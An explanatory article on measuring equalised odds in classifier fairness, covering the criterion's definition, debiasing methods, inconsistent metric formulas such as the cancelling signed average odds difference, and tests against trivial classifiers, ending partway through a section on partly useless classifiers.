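# Measuring fairness gains under equalised odds: the metrics, their flaws, and how to compare debiasing methods fairly

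## Equalised odds and the question a debiasing comparison asks

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. A classifier meets the criterion if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every social group. Many classifiers fail it, so computer scientists have developed many debiasing methods, which change the data, the training or the predictions to shrink the gap in error rates between groups. Anyone choosing among these methods needs to know how much each one shrinks the gap and what it makes worse.

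Unequal error rates became a public issue in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS had roughly the same overall error rate for black and white defendants, but wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. In the same year, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) formalised the error-rate idea as equalised odds, which researchers still use, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

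### The criterion in numbers

Suppose an organisation decides on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two protected groups, A and B. A protected group is a category, such as a race or a sex, for which unequal treatment raises legal or moral concern. Each applicant has a label, the true outcome as recorded in the data, which is either qualified (positive) or unqualified (negative). Group A has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, and group B has 200 qualified and 800 unqualified. A model trained without regard to fairness accepts some applicants and rejects the rest. A confusion table counts the applicants with each combination of label and decision.

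| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted (true positives) | 400 | 120 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified, accepted (false positives) | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 720 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive. Here it is 400 out of 500 in group A and 120 out of 200 in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is 1,640 out of 2,000, or 0.82, across both groups.

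The model is slightly more accurate for group B, yet it rejects 40% of the qualified people in B and only 20% of those in A. Its accuracy in B comes mostly from the 720 unqualified people it correctly rejects. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a starker example of a hypothetical system that judges medical urgency with a 15% error rate in every group. In one group all the errors are routine patients marked as urgent, and in another they are all emergencies marked as routine.

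Hardt and colleagues' definition keeps the two kinds of error apart. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its decision and the person's group are statistically independent once the label is fixed. With two groups and two labels this means

Pr(accept | group A, label y) = Pr(accept | group B, label y), for y = qualified and for y = unqualified.

The equation for qualified people makes the TPRs equal, and the equation for unqualified people makes the FPRs equal. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement from the same paper, keeps only the equation for qualified people. It suits decisions where people want to be accepted. In lending, for example, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but lets that chance differ between groups for people who would default. The model in the example fails both requirements, with a TPR gap of 0.20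 and an FPR gap of 0.10. Equalised odds doesn't specify how to combine the two gaps into one score, and metrics differ in how they do it.

### Why not simply equal selection rates?

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires only that the classifier accept the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues repeated two criticisms of it that Cynthia Dwork and others had already made. The first is that it does not ensure fair treatment. The organisation could accept 200 qualified people from group A and 200 unqualified people from group B and still pass, because it would be accepting 20% of each group. This can happen without malice when the training data contain too few members of one group for the model to tell which of them are qualified. The second is that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier here, because accepting exactly the qualified applicants means accepting 50%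 of group A and 20% of group B. The perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, since its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) sets out the arithmetic connecting the two criteria. A group's selection rate equals its base rate (the share of its members who are truly positive) times its TPR, plus the remaining share times its FPR. That gives 0.50 for group A and 0.20 for group B, a gap of 0.30. Of this, 0.10 comes from the difference in TPR, 0.05 from the difference in FPR, and 0.15 from the different base rates. If group A had group B's error rates, equalised odds would hold exactly and a selection gap of 0.15 would remain. In general, the remaining gap is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), so it is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as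 a coin flip does. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion graphically. Evaluators often report both gaps anyway. For example, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports them in all eight of its test domains, including law school, agriculture and consumer lending.

Like the coin flip, a classifier that rejects everybody satisfies equalised odds perfectly, because its TPR and FPR are zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues recognised this weakness from the start. They assigned a loss to each kind of wrong decision and looked for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalised odds. A comparison that reports only the gap leaves out the loss they were trying to minimise.

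The cost can be large. Hardt and colleagues analysed 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute (four categories) and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for the other groups, and a lender under equalised odds cannot use that extra precision. These percentages are specific to this lender and these scores. A better score would reduce the cost of both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

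### Three places to intervene

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) sorts debiasing methods by where they act, into pre-processing, constrained learning and post-processing.

Pre-processing changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. A simple version, reweighing, weights each person so that group and label are no longer correlated. In the example, 35% of all applicants are qualified, so each group would have 350 qualified people if there were no correlation. A qualified member of group B gets a weight of 350/200, or 1.75, and a qualified member of group A gets 0.70. Unqualified members get about 0.81 in B and 1.30 in A. More elaborate versions replace each person's features with new ones that carry as little information as possible about the group and as much as possible about everything else. Neither method uses the TPR or the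 FPR, so we have to measure them after training to find out whether the gap has closed.

Constrained learning, which most papers call in-processing, changes the training. A learning algorithm normally adjusts its parameters to minimise a loss, which measures its mistakes. Debiasing adds a penalty for unfairness, so the algorithm minimises loss + λ × gap, where λ is a number the developer sets. At λ = 0 the result is the ordinary model. As λ grows, the gap counts for more, and at some point the easiest way to lower the total may be to give nearly everyone the same answer. Because error rates jump whenever a single decision flips, many methods penalise a smoother substitute for the gap. Others treat the gap as a hard limit and train a collection of models that jointly meet it. Both approaches give the developer a range of classifiers, one for each setting.

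Post-processing, which includes Hardt and colleagues' own method, changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Suppose the organisation in the example has only the model's yes or no and the applicant's group. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds randomly selects 7 in every 32 acceptances in group A to turn into rejections, and 1 in every 16 rejections in group B to turn into acceptances. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.625 and an FPR of about 0.156, and overall accuracy drops from 0.82 to about 0.77. If the model also gives a score, the organisation can do better by setting a separate cut-off for each group and randomising decisions only for people near their group's cut-off. This adjustment is close to optimal when the scores are close to optimal. Equal opportunity can usually be achieved without randomising any decisions.

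### Objections to closing the gap

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the standard counterexample. US police and courts arrest and convict black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so arrest records misstate who offended. Weerts and colleagues describe a bank whose clerks are more lenient with men's repayment deadlines than with women's, so women's files show more late payments. If the records in the example mark some qualified members of group B as unqualified, accepting those people counts as a false positive, and a model that learns to reject them scores higher on measured accuracy. Error-rate metrics cannot detect this because they all count errors against the recorded labels.

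Measuring equalised odds also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and someone has to choose the groups. Bian and You (2025) point out in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that most fairness measures assume a single attribute with two values. A classifier can close the gap in error rates between women and men and still leave a wide one between older and younger women.

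A deeper objection accepts the labels and the groups but denies that a gap in error rates is a fault. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue this using diabetes screening in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In survey data on about 15,000 US adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. Suppose doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, the level at which a test becomes worthwhile. The false positive rate is then 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans, although every patient faced the same standard. Equalising the two rates would mean testing some White patients who are better off without a test, or not testing some Asian patients who would benefit from one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy produces unequal false positive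 rates. They argue that the gap reflects how risk is distributed within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

Post-processing in the example makes an acceptance even weaker evidence that someone in group B is qualified. Before the adjustment, 80% of the people accepted from group A and 60% of those accepted from group B were qualified. Afterwards the figures are 80% and 50%. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between equal error rates and equally informative predictions. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) compares such criteria using an identity that explains the conflict. The share of accepted people who are qualified equals the TPR times the base rate, divided by the selection rate. If the error rates match and the base rates do not, that share must differ between groups unless the classifier makes no false positives or accepts no qualified people.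 The adjustment also relies on coin flips, so two identical applicants from group A can get different answers. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines this conflict between group and individual fairness.

Weerts and colleagues relate the general worry to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a model predicts badly for one group, moving the cut-offs can make the rates match only by worsening predictions for the other groups, because it cannot improve predictions for that group.

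Hardt and colleagues partly conceded this point in their original paper, where they offered the criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". They supported this by imagining two worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses a direct marker of group membership. In the other, it uses only something like wealth, which determines who repays. Score, group and label have identical statistics in both worlds, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell the worlds apart. A gap is a reason to investigate, and the investigation needs information beyond those variables.

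But sometimes the investigation does find a wrong. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that presents differently in women and men, and a model whose inputs help to diagnose it in women but are much less useful for men. If the disease is equally common in both sexes, the men's higher error rates come from the model and not from a difference in base rates. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening the predictions for others. The diabetes case is not a counterexample to this view, because no different model could have served those patients better. But it is a reason not to force every gap to zero, and so not to credit a debiasing method for a small gap before checking how the method achieved it.

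### What a comparison should establish

A debiasing comparison should test whether one method leaves a smaller equalised odds gap than another on new data when the resulting models are equally useful, and whether the method itself causes the difference.

Equal usefulness matters because almost any method can reduce the gap by making worse decisions. Suppose one method reduces the TPR gap in the example to 0.02 with an accuracy of 0.70, and another reduces it to 0.05 with an accuracy of 0.81. These results don't show which method is better, because the first might leave a gap larger than 0.05 if its developer set it to keep an accuracy of 0.81. Running it at that setting would show whether it does.

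New data matter because a method can overfit the gap as easily as it can overfit the labels. The post-processing rule above has a gap of exactly zero on the 2,000 applicants used to fit it, but it will almost certainly have some gap on the next 2,000. Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming they knew the true distribution of scores, groups and labels, which is reasonable in a theory paper. An evaluator has only a sample. In this one, group B contains only 200 qualified people, so accepting ten more or ten fewer of them changes its TPR by 0.05.

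The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A debiasing method comes with an underlying model, tuned settings and often a fairness target that its developers chose. If one method uses a stronger model, or its developers tried a hundred settings where the rival's tried five, it may come out ahead for reasons unrelated to debiasing. Beating the ordinary model that both methods are compared with also proves little if nobody has tuned that model.

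## How the standard metrics turn equalised odds into a number

Researchers who rank debiasing methods usually want a single number, so they need a formula that combines the TPR and FPR gaps. The table applies the common formulas to the running example, where the two gaps are 0.20 and 0.10. A gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates, while a signed difference is group B's rate minus group A's. A ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for the TPR and 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 for the FPR.

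| Metric | Formula | Range | Ideal value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute gap | (TPR gap + FPR gap) / 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Sum of the gaps | TPR gap + FPR gap | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Signed average odds difference | (signed TPR difference + signed FPR difference) / 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Equal opportunity difference | signed TPR difference | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
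| Equalised odds ratio, worst case | smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equalised odds ratio, mean | (TPR ratio + FPR ratio) / 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

Many researchers take their code from one of two open-source toolkits. Fairlearn returns the larger gap unless the user asks for the mean. IBM's AIF360 has one function for the signed average and another for the mean absolute gap. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum, which it calls disparate mistreatment.

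The sum is always twice the mean, so both put methods in the same order, but the larger gap can give a different order. Suppose one method leaves gaps of 0.12 and 0.12, and another leaves 0.15 and 0.03. The first does better on the larger gap (0.12 against 0.15), and the second does better on the mean (0.09 against 0.12). Neither difference can exceed the larger gap, so this metric suits someone who can't accept a big disparity in either kind of error. However, it doesn't change when a method reduces only the smaller gap. If a method removed an FPR gap of 0.10 and left a TPR gap of 0.20 unchanged, the mean would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 and the larger gap would stay at 0.20.

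Ratios need more care because they depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The model accepts 80% of qualified people in A and 60% in B, a ratio of 0.75. It rejects 20% and 40% of them, a ratio of 0.50. The difference is 0.20 either way, since the decisions are the same. Ratios also make small differences between low rates look large. FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 have the same ratio as FPRs of 0.20 and 0.10. Fairlearn's ratio uses the TPR and the FPR, so a large disparity in rejections of qualified people can look small when both TPRs are high.

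### One name, several formulas

Papers use the abbreviation EOD for different metrics. In *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) and *FairBalance* (2021), which proposes a pre-processing method, it means the equal opportunity difference. In *CAFP* (2026), whose method averages a model's predictions for a person under each group label, it means the equalised odds difference. A model with a TPR gap of 0.02 and an FPR gap of 0.30 would have an EOD of 0.02 under the first definition. Under the second, its EOD would be 0.30 if the metric uses the larger gap, or 0.16 if it uses the mean of the two.

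DEO has the same problem. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) use it for the "difference in equality of opportunity", which they compute as the absolute gap in false negative rates. This equals the TPR gap, because the false negative rate is 1 − TPR. In *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification*, Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022) use it for the "difference of equalised odds". They report a maximum and an average version, and note that other papers aggregate it in other ways.

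Even the name of a toolkit's function may not identify the metric. Fairlearn's "equalised odds difference" can be either the larger gap or the average of the two, but in an earlier version it could only be the larger gap. In AIF360, the mean absolute gap is called `average_odds_error` in the newer interface and `average_abs_odds_difference` in the older one. Both names are easy to confuse with `average_odds_difference`, the signed average, which has a serious flaw.

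### How the signed average cancels

Suppose a different model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in group A, and a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20 in group B. Group B fares worse on both counts. The model rejects 30% of its qualified members, against 20% in A, and wrongly accepts 20% of its unqualified members, against 10% in A. The signed average odds difference is

((0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.80)) / 2 = 0,

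which is a perfect score. The larger gap and the mean absolute gap are both 0.10.

Equalised odds guarantees that `average_odds_difference` is 0, but a value of 0 guarantees only that TPR + FPR is the same in both groups. The metric's documentation, however, states that "a value of 0 indicates equality of odds". In April 2024, the user AndreFCruz opened an issue on AIF360's public tracker, calling the metric "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation" in the title.

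Fairlearn's developers ran into the flaw when a contributor proposed adding "average odds" to the toolkit. In the public discussion, Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, Miro Dudík noticed that the contributor's code took absolute values before averaging, while AIF360's definition lets the two differences "cancel out". Another developer was very surprised that AIF360 would allow this, since people look at the two rates separately to avoid the offsetting that happens in overall accuracy. One developer also had a reservation about any average, signed or not, because a very low rate of one error could make up for a very high rate of the other, and generally advises people to compute the two error rates as separate metrics. Dudík suggested adding an option to the existing function instead of a new metric, and Fairlearn users now get the mean through that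 option.

(TPR + FPR)/2 is the share of a group that the model would accept if exactly half the group were qualified. The signed average is therefore the demographic parity difference recalculated as though both groups had a base rate of 50%. An evaluator can use it to see which group the model tends to accept more readily. *FairBalance* pairs it with the equal opportunity difference, which is sound because if the TPRs are equal and the signed average is 0, the FPRs must also be equal.

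In practice the flaw matters most after debiasing. An ordinary model often favours one group with both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, so the two differences have the same sign and don't cancel. A debiasing method pushes them towards zero, and one may overshoot and change sign. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed results for three datasets, with medians over 25 runs. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with the same model after reweighing.

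| Data | Model | Signed average | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | −0.252 | 0.252 |
| COMPAS | Reweighed | −0.018 | 0.029 |
| Heart disease | Ordinary | −0.162 | 0.162 |
| Heart disease | Reweighed | −0.060 | 0.106 |
| German credit | Ordinary | −0.221 | 0.221 |
| German credit | Reweighed | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The two metrics agree in size for every ordinary model but diverge for every reweighed one. On the heart disease data, reweighing cuts the signed average by 63% but the mean absolute gap by only 35%, because it leaves the TPR and FPR differences with opposite signs. Their medians after reweighing were +0.13 and −0.13, so older patients, whom the researchers had coded as the disadvantaged group, now had fewer errors of both kinds than younger ones. AIF360's rule of thumb treats values between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, so the signed average passes even though both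 of its components fail. These rates are rough because the dataset has only 297 patients. Part of the divergence also comes from variation between runs, since a difference that is positive in one run and negative in the next has a median near zero.

Rosa and colleagues use a third measure, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which has the opposite blind spot. If a group has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, its accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which doesn't change when both rates rise or fall by the same amount. A group with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 is as accurate as one with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0, so the standard deviation is zero even though the TPR and FPR gaps are both 0.20. The measure can therefore be zero when equalised odds fails badly, although Rosa and colleagues describe all their metrics as distances from true equalised odds. In the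 running example, where the accuracies are 0.80 and 0.84, it is 0.02.

### More than two groups or two classes

Real datasets often have more than two groups, and many classifiers choose among more than two classes. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough* (a different paper with the same main title), study a dataset of biographies in which the task is to predict a person's profession. It has 28 professions and four groups, formed by combining gender with economic status. Each profession has its own TPR in each group (for example, the share of that group's nurses whom the model identifies as nurses), so a single fairness score has to summarise 112 rates.

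Han and colleagues compute the number in two steps. They first combine the groups within each class, which gives one number per class, and then combine the classes. The order matters because combining the classes first would mostly measure how well the model handles rare classes. With two classes, the TPR of the negative class is 1 − FPR, so its gap equals the FPR gap and the procedure covers equalised odds. An evaluator who keeps only the positive class in the second step measures equal opportunity.

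The evaluator first has to choose what to combine. Han and colleagues distinguish scores, gaps and ratios. A score is the group's own rate. Their gap is the distance between the group's rate and the average rate, and a ratio is the group's rate divided by that average. With two groups at 0.80 and 0.60, the average is 0.70, so each group's gap is 0.10, half the difference between the groups. Fairlearn can also measure distances from the overall rate, which gives larger groups more weight. In the example, 520 of 700 qualified people are accepted, so the overall TPR is 0.74 and group B falls short of it by 0.14.

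The evaluator then needs a rule for combining these values. Most of the rules in use are cases of the generalised mean,

M_p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

This mean is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the quadratic mean, which gives large values more influence, when p = 2. It approaches the largest value as p goes to infinity and the smallest as p goes to minus infinity. A public competition on detecting toxic comments used p = −5 on the groups' scores, so the groups with the lowest scores counted most.

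The choice of p can change which model scores as fairer. For example, across four groups, model X might have TPRs of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, and model Y might have 0.90, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.65.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the mean (p = 1) | 0.113 | 0.125 | X |
| Quadratic mean of the gaps (p = 2) | 0.130 | 0.125 | Y |
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.30 | 0.25 | Y |
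| Lowest rate | 0.60 | 0.65 | Y |

Model X treats three groups equally well and one badly, and model Y treats two groups moderately badly. An average spreads X's one large gap over four groups, while the other rules give it more weight. Han and colleagues recommend choosing according to the purpose. For someone who cares most about the worst-off group, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, they recommend using scores and reporting the minimum. For someone who cares about inequality between groups, they recommend gaps, which are on the same scale as the rates, or ratios if relative differences matter. In their experiments, they average the gaps over groups and take the quadratic mean over classes, so that the least fair professions count for more.

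Some published rules for many groups don't measure a gap between them. d'Alosio and Moussa test their method on intersectional groups, such as women of a particular race, using a worst-case and an average version of each metric. The worst-case version subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, as Fairlearn does. The average version, as printed for demographic parity, is just the mean of the subgroups' selection rates. A model that accepts exactly 35% of every subgroup would therefore score 0.35, while a model that accepts small but unequal shares could score much better.

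### Measures reported alongside the gap

Three other measures often appear next to the equalised odds gap. The most common is the demographic parity difference, which is 0.30 in the example, or 0.40 as a ratio. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* shows that it doesn't determine the equal opportunity difference, because the same selection gap can occur with many different TPR gaps.

Researchers often compare the ratio with 0.8, citing the "four-fifths rule". Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns against this. The rule, which was never about error rates, comes from US federal employment law, where it helps to establish an initial case of discrimination for a court to examine. Fairlearn's documentation does not treat it as valid elsewhere.

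Bias amplification measures how far a model exaggerates an association between group and outcome already present in the labels. A simple version for two groups subtracts the gap in base rates from the gap in selection rates. In the example, the model wrongly rejects 100 people in A and wrongly accepts 100 others, and it makes 80 of each error in B. Because the two errors balance within each group, each group's selection rate equals its base rate and bias amplification is zero. Reporting only this measure would therefore miss the difference in error rates between the groups.

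The third measure uses the scores that most classifiers produce before applying a cut-off, or decision threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the groups' score distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions with shares p and q in each score band, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the bands. They add the divergences in both directions, separately for people with positive and negative labels.

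Suppose the scores of the qualified people in the example fall into three bands.

| Score band | Qualified people in A | Qualified people in B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 30% | 10% |
| Low | 20% | 40% |

If the organisation accepts the high and middle bands, the TPRs are 0.80 and 0.60, as before. If it accepts only the high band, both are 0.50 and the equal opportunity difference falls to zero. The two-way KL divergence is 0.36 in both cases. Every metric in the first table depends on the threshold in this way, as do demographic parity, bias amplification and the standard deviation of accuracy. A debiasing method could therefore appear better than another only because their thresholds differ.

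*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) links the gap at a single threshold to the difference between the groups' score distributions. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the groups' score densities differ by at most ε₀ among negative cases and ε₁ among positive cases, the mean absolute gap at threshold t is at most (ε₀ + ε₁)/2 times the smaller of t and 1 − t. Similar score distributions therefore guarantee a small gap at every threshold. The gap also shrinks to zero as t approaches 0 or 1, where the model accepts everyone or nobody, so a small gap at an extreme threshold is not evidence of a fairer model.

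KL divergence is stricter, since it is zero only when the distributions match and equalised odds holds at every threshold. But it is harder to interpret. It has no upper limit, and it counts differences far from any cut-off an organisation would use. It also becomes infinite if one group has nobody in a band where the other has somebody, so Ramaswamy and colleagues smooth their histograms first. Finally, it can't assess a post-processing method that changes only the final decisions.

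Another metric averages the TPR difference over all thresholds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) calls this the average equality gap, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and defines a counterpart for true negative rates. The differences keep their signs, so they can again cancel, this time across thresholds, if one group has the higher TPR at low thresholds and the lower TPR at high ones. A value of 0 guarantees only that the TPRs match at some threshold, which may not be the one in use.

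### Does the choice of metric change the winner?

In *FairRF*, d'Alosio and Moussa propose a method that searches over the settings of a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) and over random changes to the protected attribute in the training data. They compare it with established debiasing methods on five datasets, with 20 different training and test splits. For each pairing of a fairness metric with a performance metric, they pool all the methods' results, keep those that no other result beats on both metrics, and count how many came from each method.

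Reweighing with logistic regression did best on demographic parity, and a post-processing method that targets equalised odds, applied to a random forest, did best on average odds. No method clearly won on equal opportunity. These results make sense because reweighing removes the correlation between group and label in the training data, which directly affects selection rates, while the post-processing method adjusts error rates directly. A method's score therefore depends partly on whether its target matches the metric. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the metric's effect on the debiasing results, since the two winners used different underlying models. D'Alosio and Moussa also give the signed formula for average odds, so differences of opposite sign may have cancelled out and improved some methods' scores.

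*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports experiments in which the better of two methods depends on the metric. Compared with ordinary training, reweighing reduced the equalised odds gap across intersectional groups by an average of 0.417 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the worst-served group by 0.125 points. Feature mixing widened the gap by 0.408 points but raised the worst-served group's accuracy by 0.096 points. All these changes are under half a percentage point, and few organisations would notice them.

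Majumder and colleagues studied disagreement between metrics on a larger scale. They computed 26 metrics of classifiers' predictions and four metrics of the data themselves on seven datasets, and labelled each result fair or unfair using AIF360's ranges (−0.1 to 0.1 for differences, 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios). For logistic regression, the share of the 26 metrics with unfair results ranged from 23% on student grades to 77% on Titanic passengers. The metrics still disagreed after debiasing. On the Adult census data, used to predict who has a high income, reweighing moved 13 of the 26 towards their ideal values and the other 13 away.

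They then grouped the metrics by how closely their values moved together across runs, datasets and models. The 26 formed seven clusters, and the four data metrics formed three. The signed average was in the same cluster as demographic parity, to which it is closely related algebraically, and the separate rate differences. The mean absolute gap was in another cluster. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and then testing one metric from each relevant cluster. That advice is risky for equalised odds because the TPR difference and the FPR difference share a cluster. Metrics that usually move together can still diverge under a particular debiasing method, as the heart disease results show, and a comparison needs to detect those cases.

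The percentages also need some caution. The list of 26 includes six metrics that hardly respond to the data, as well as the overall selection rate with an ideal value of 0, by which a model that rejects everybody would be ideal. The results also depend on the range counted as fair. On the German credit data, the median TPR difference was −0.077, which counts as fair, while the corresponding ratio of false negative rates was 3.4, far outside the fair range. The published table also contains at least one plain error. It labels the German data fair by the TPR difference and unfair by the false negative rate difference, although one is the negative of the other. The broad finding that metrics disagree survives these problems, and it has separate support from face recognition. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that verdicts on the same model changed with the metric, and that changing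 the grouping of people or the threshold made the disagreement worse. It proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure the inconsistency. Such an index can show that the result depends on the metric, but someone still has to decide which errors matter.

### What to report

Han and colleagues offer a checklist for anyone who publishes a fairness score:

1. Statistics of the dataset, such as how many people have each combination of group and label, and the size of the training and test portions.
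2. The rate that the score compares, such as the TPR.
3. The unit of comparison: score, gap, ratio or something else.
4. The rule for combining groups, and the reason for choosing it.
5. The rule for combining classes, and the reason for choosing it.

For equalised odds, we should also report the decision threshold, whether it differs between groups, and the full formula, since a name such as EOD or even "average odds" isn't enough. If we need a single headline number, the larger gap is the safest choice with two groups, because it is zero only when equalised odds holds and neither kind of error can offset the other. We should never use the signed average as the headline number.

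The most useful addition is the TPR and FPR for every group, with the number of people behind each rate. In the example, the eight counts in the confusion table supply all of these. From those counts a reader can recompute every metric in this section except the two that need scores, see which group a gap favours, and check whether a method that does best on one formula also does best on the others. For the biographies dataset, this means publishing 112 TPRs for each model, which is too many for a results table but would fit easily in a data file.

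## Testing a metric on classifiers that are useless

A fairness gap measures how much error rates differ between groups, so it can be small even when the error rates are high. Researchers should therefore check how a gap metric scores useless classifiers before using it to rank debiasing methods. Three are enough: one that rejects everyone ("always no"), one that accepts everyone ("always yes"), and one that ignores the applicant and flips a fair coin. If any of them scores better than an ordinary model, a good score alone is not evidence that a method has reduced bias.

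The test takes a few minutes. It requires the test set's labels and groups but no model, because the predictions are all zeros, all ones, or random zeros and ones. Evaluators should run it with the same code that will score the real methods, since code often behaves unexpectedly when a rate is zero.

### Why all three get a perfect score

Equalised odds requires only that decisions be independent of group given the label. A constant decision or a coin flip meets this requirement because it is independent of everything. A classifier that accepts each person with probability q has a TPR and an FPR of q in every group, so both gaps are zero for every value of q. "Always no" is q = 0, "always yes" is q = 1 and a fair coin is q = 0.5.

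In the running example, "always no" is right about the 1,300 unqualified applicants and wrong about the 700 qualified ones, so its accuracy is 0.65. "Always yes" has an accuracy of 0.35, and the coin has an accuracy of 0.50. The ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82, but its larger gap is 0.20, so it scores worse on that metric than all three.

Choosing a different model does not avoid this problem, as Hardt and colleagues show with a drawing. They plot each group as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. Equalised odds holds when the groups' points coincide. A post-processing rule that uses only the model's yes or no and the person's group can move a group's point anywhere within a four-sided region. The region's corners are the model's own point, the point for the model with all its answers reversed, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The trivial classifiers lie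 on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is in every group's region whatever the model, so they are always available to a method that looks only for equal error rates.

The reversed model, which swaps every acceptance and rejection, is also worth testing. In the example, its TPRs are 0.20 and 0.40 and its FPRs are 0.80 and 0.90. The TPR and FPR gaps are still 0.20 and 0.10, but accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.18. A classifier that is wrong about every person has a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

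Any metric that equals zero whenever equalised odds holds must be zero for these classifiers, however it combines the TPR and FPR gaps. The same is true when there are more classes. On the biographies dataset from the previous section, a classifier that labels everybody a nurse correctly classifies every nurse and nobody else in all four groups, so there is no gap in any of the 28 professions.

A coin usually won't score exactly zero on a finite sample. With 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B, chance alone produces an average absolute TPR gap of about 0.03. Averaging the signed gaps over many runs brings the result close to zero.

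### Partly useless classifiers

Few debiasing methods reject everybody. A more likely problem is that a method makes some of its decisions worse and gets credit for the smaller gap that results.

Suppose someone picks a share s of the ordinary model's decisions at random, without looking at the person's label or group, and replaces them with the output of a trivial classifier that accepts with probability q. Each group's TPR then becomes

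new rate = (1 − s) × old rate + s × q.

Subtracting group B's new rate from group A's gives

new difference = (1 − s) × old difference,

because the term s × q is the same in both groups and cancels. The same steps work for the FPR and for the selection rate. Every difference between the groups therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − s, and it makes no difference whether the replacement is "no", "yes" or a coin. Any summary that scales with the differences shrinks equally, including the larger gap, the mean absolute gap, the sum, the signed average and the generalised means that Han and colleagues describe. The cancellation does require s and q to be the same in both groups.

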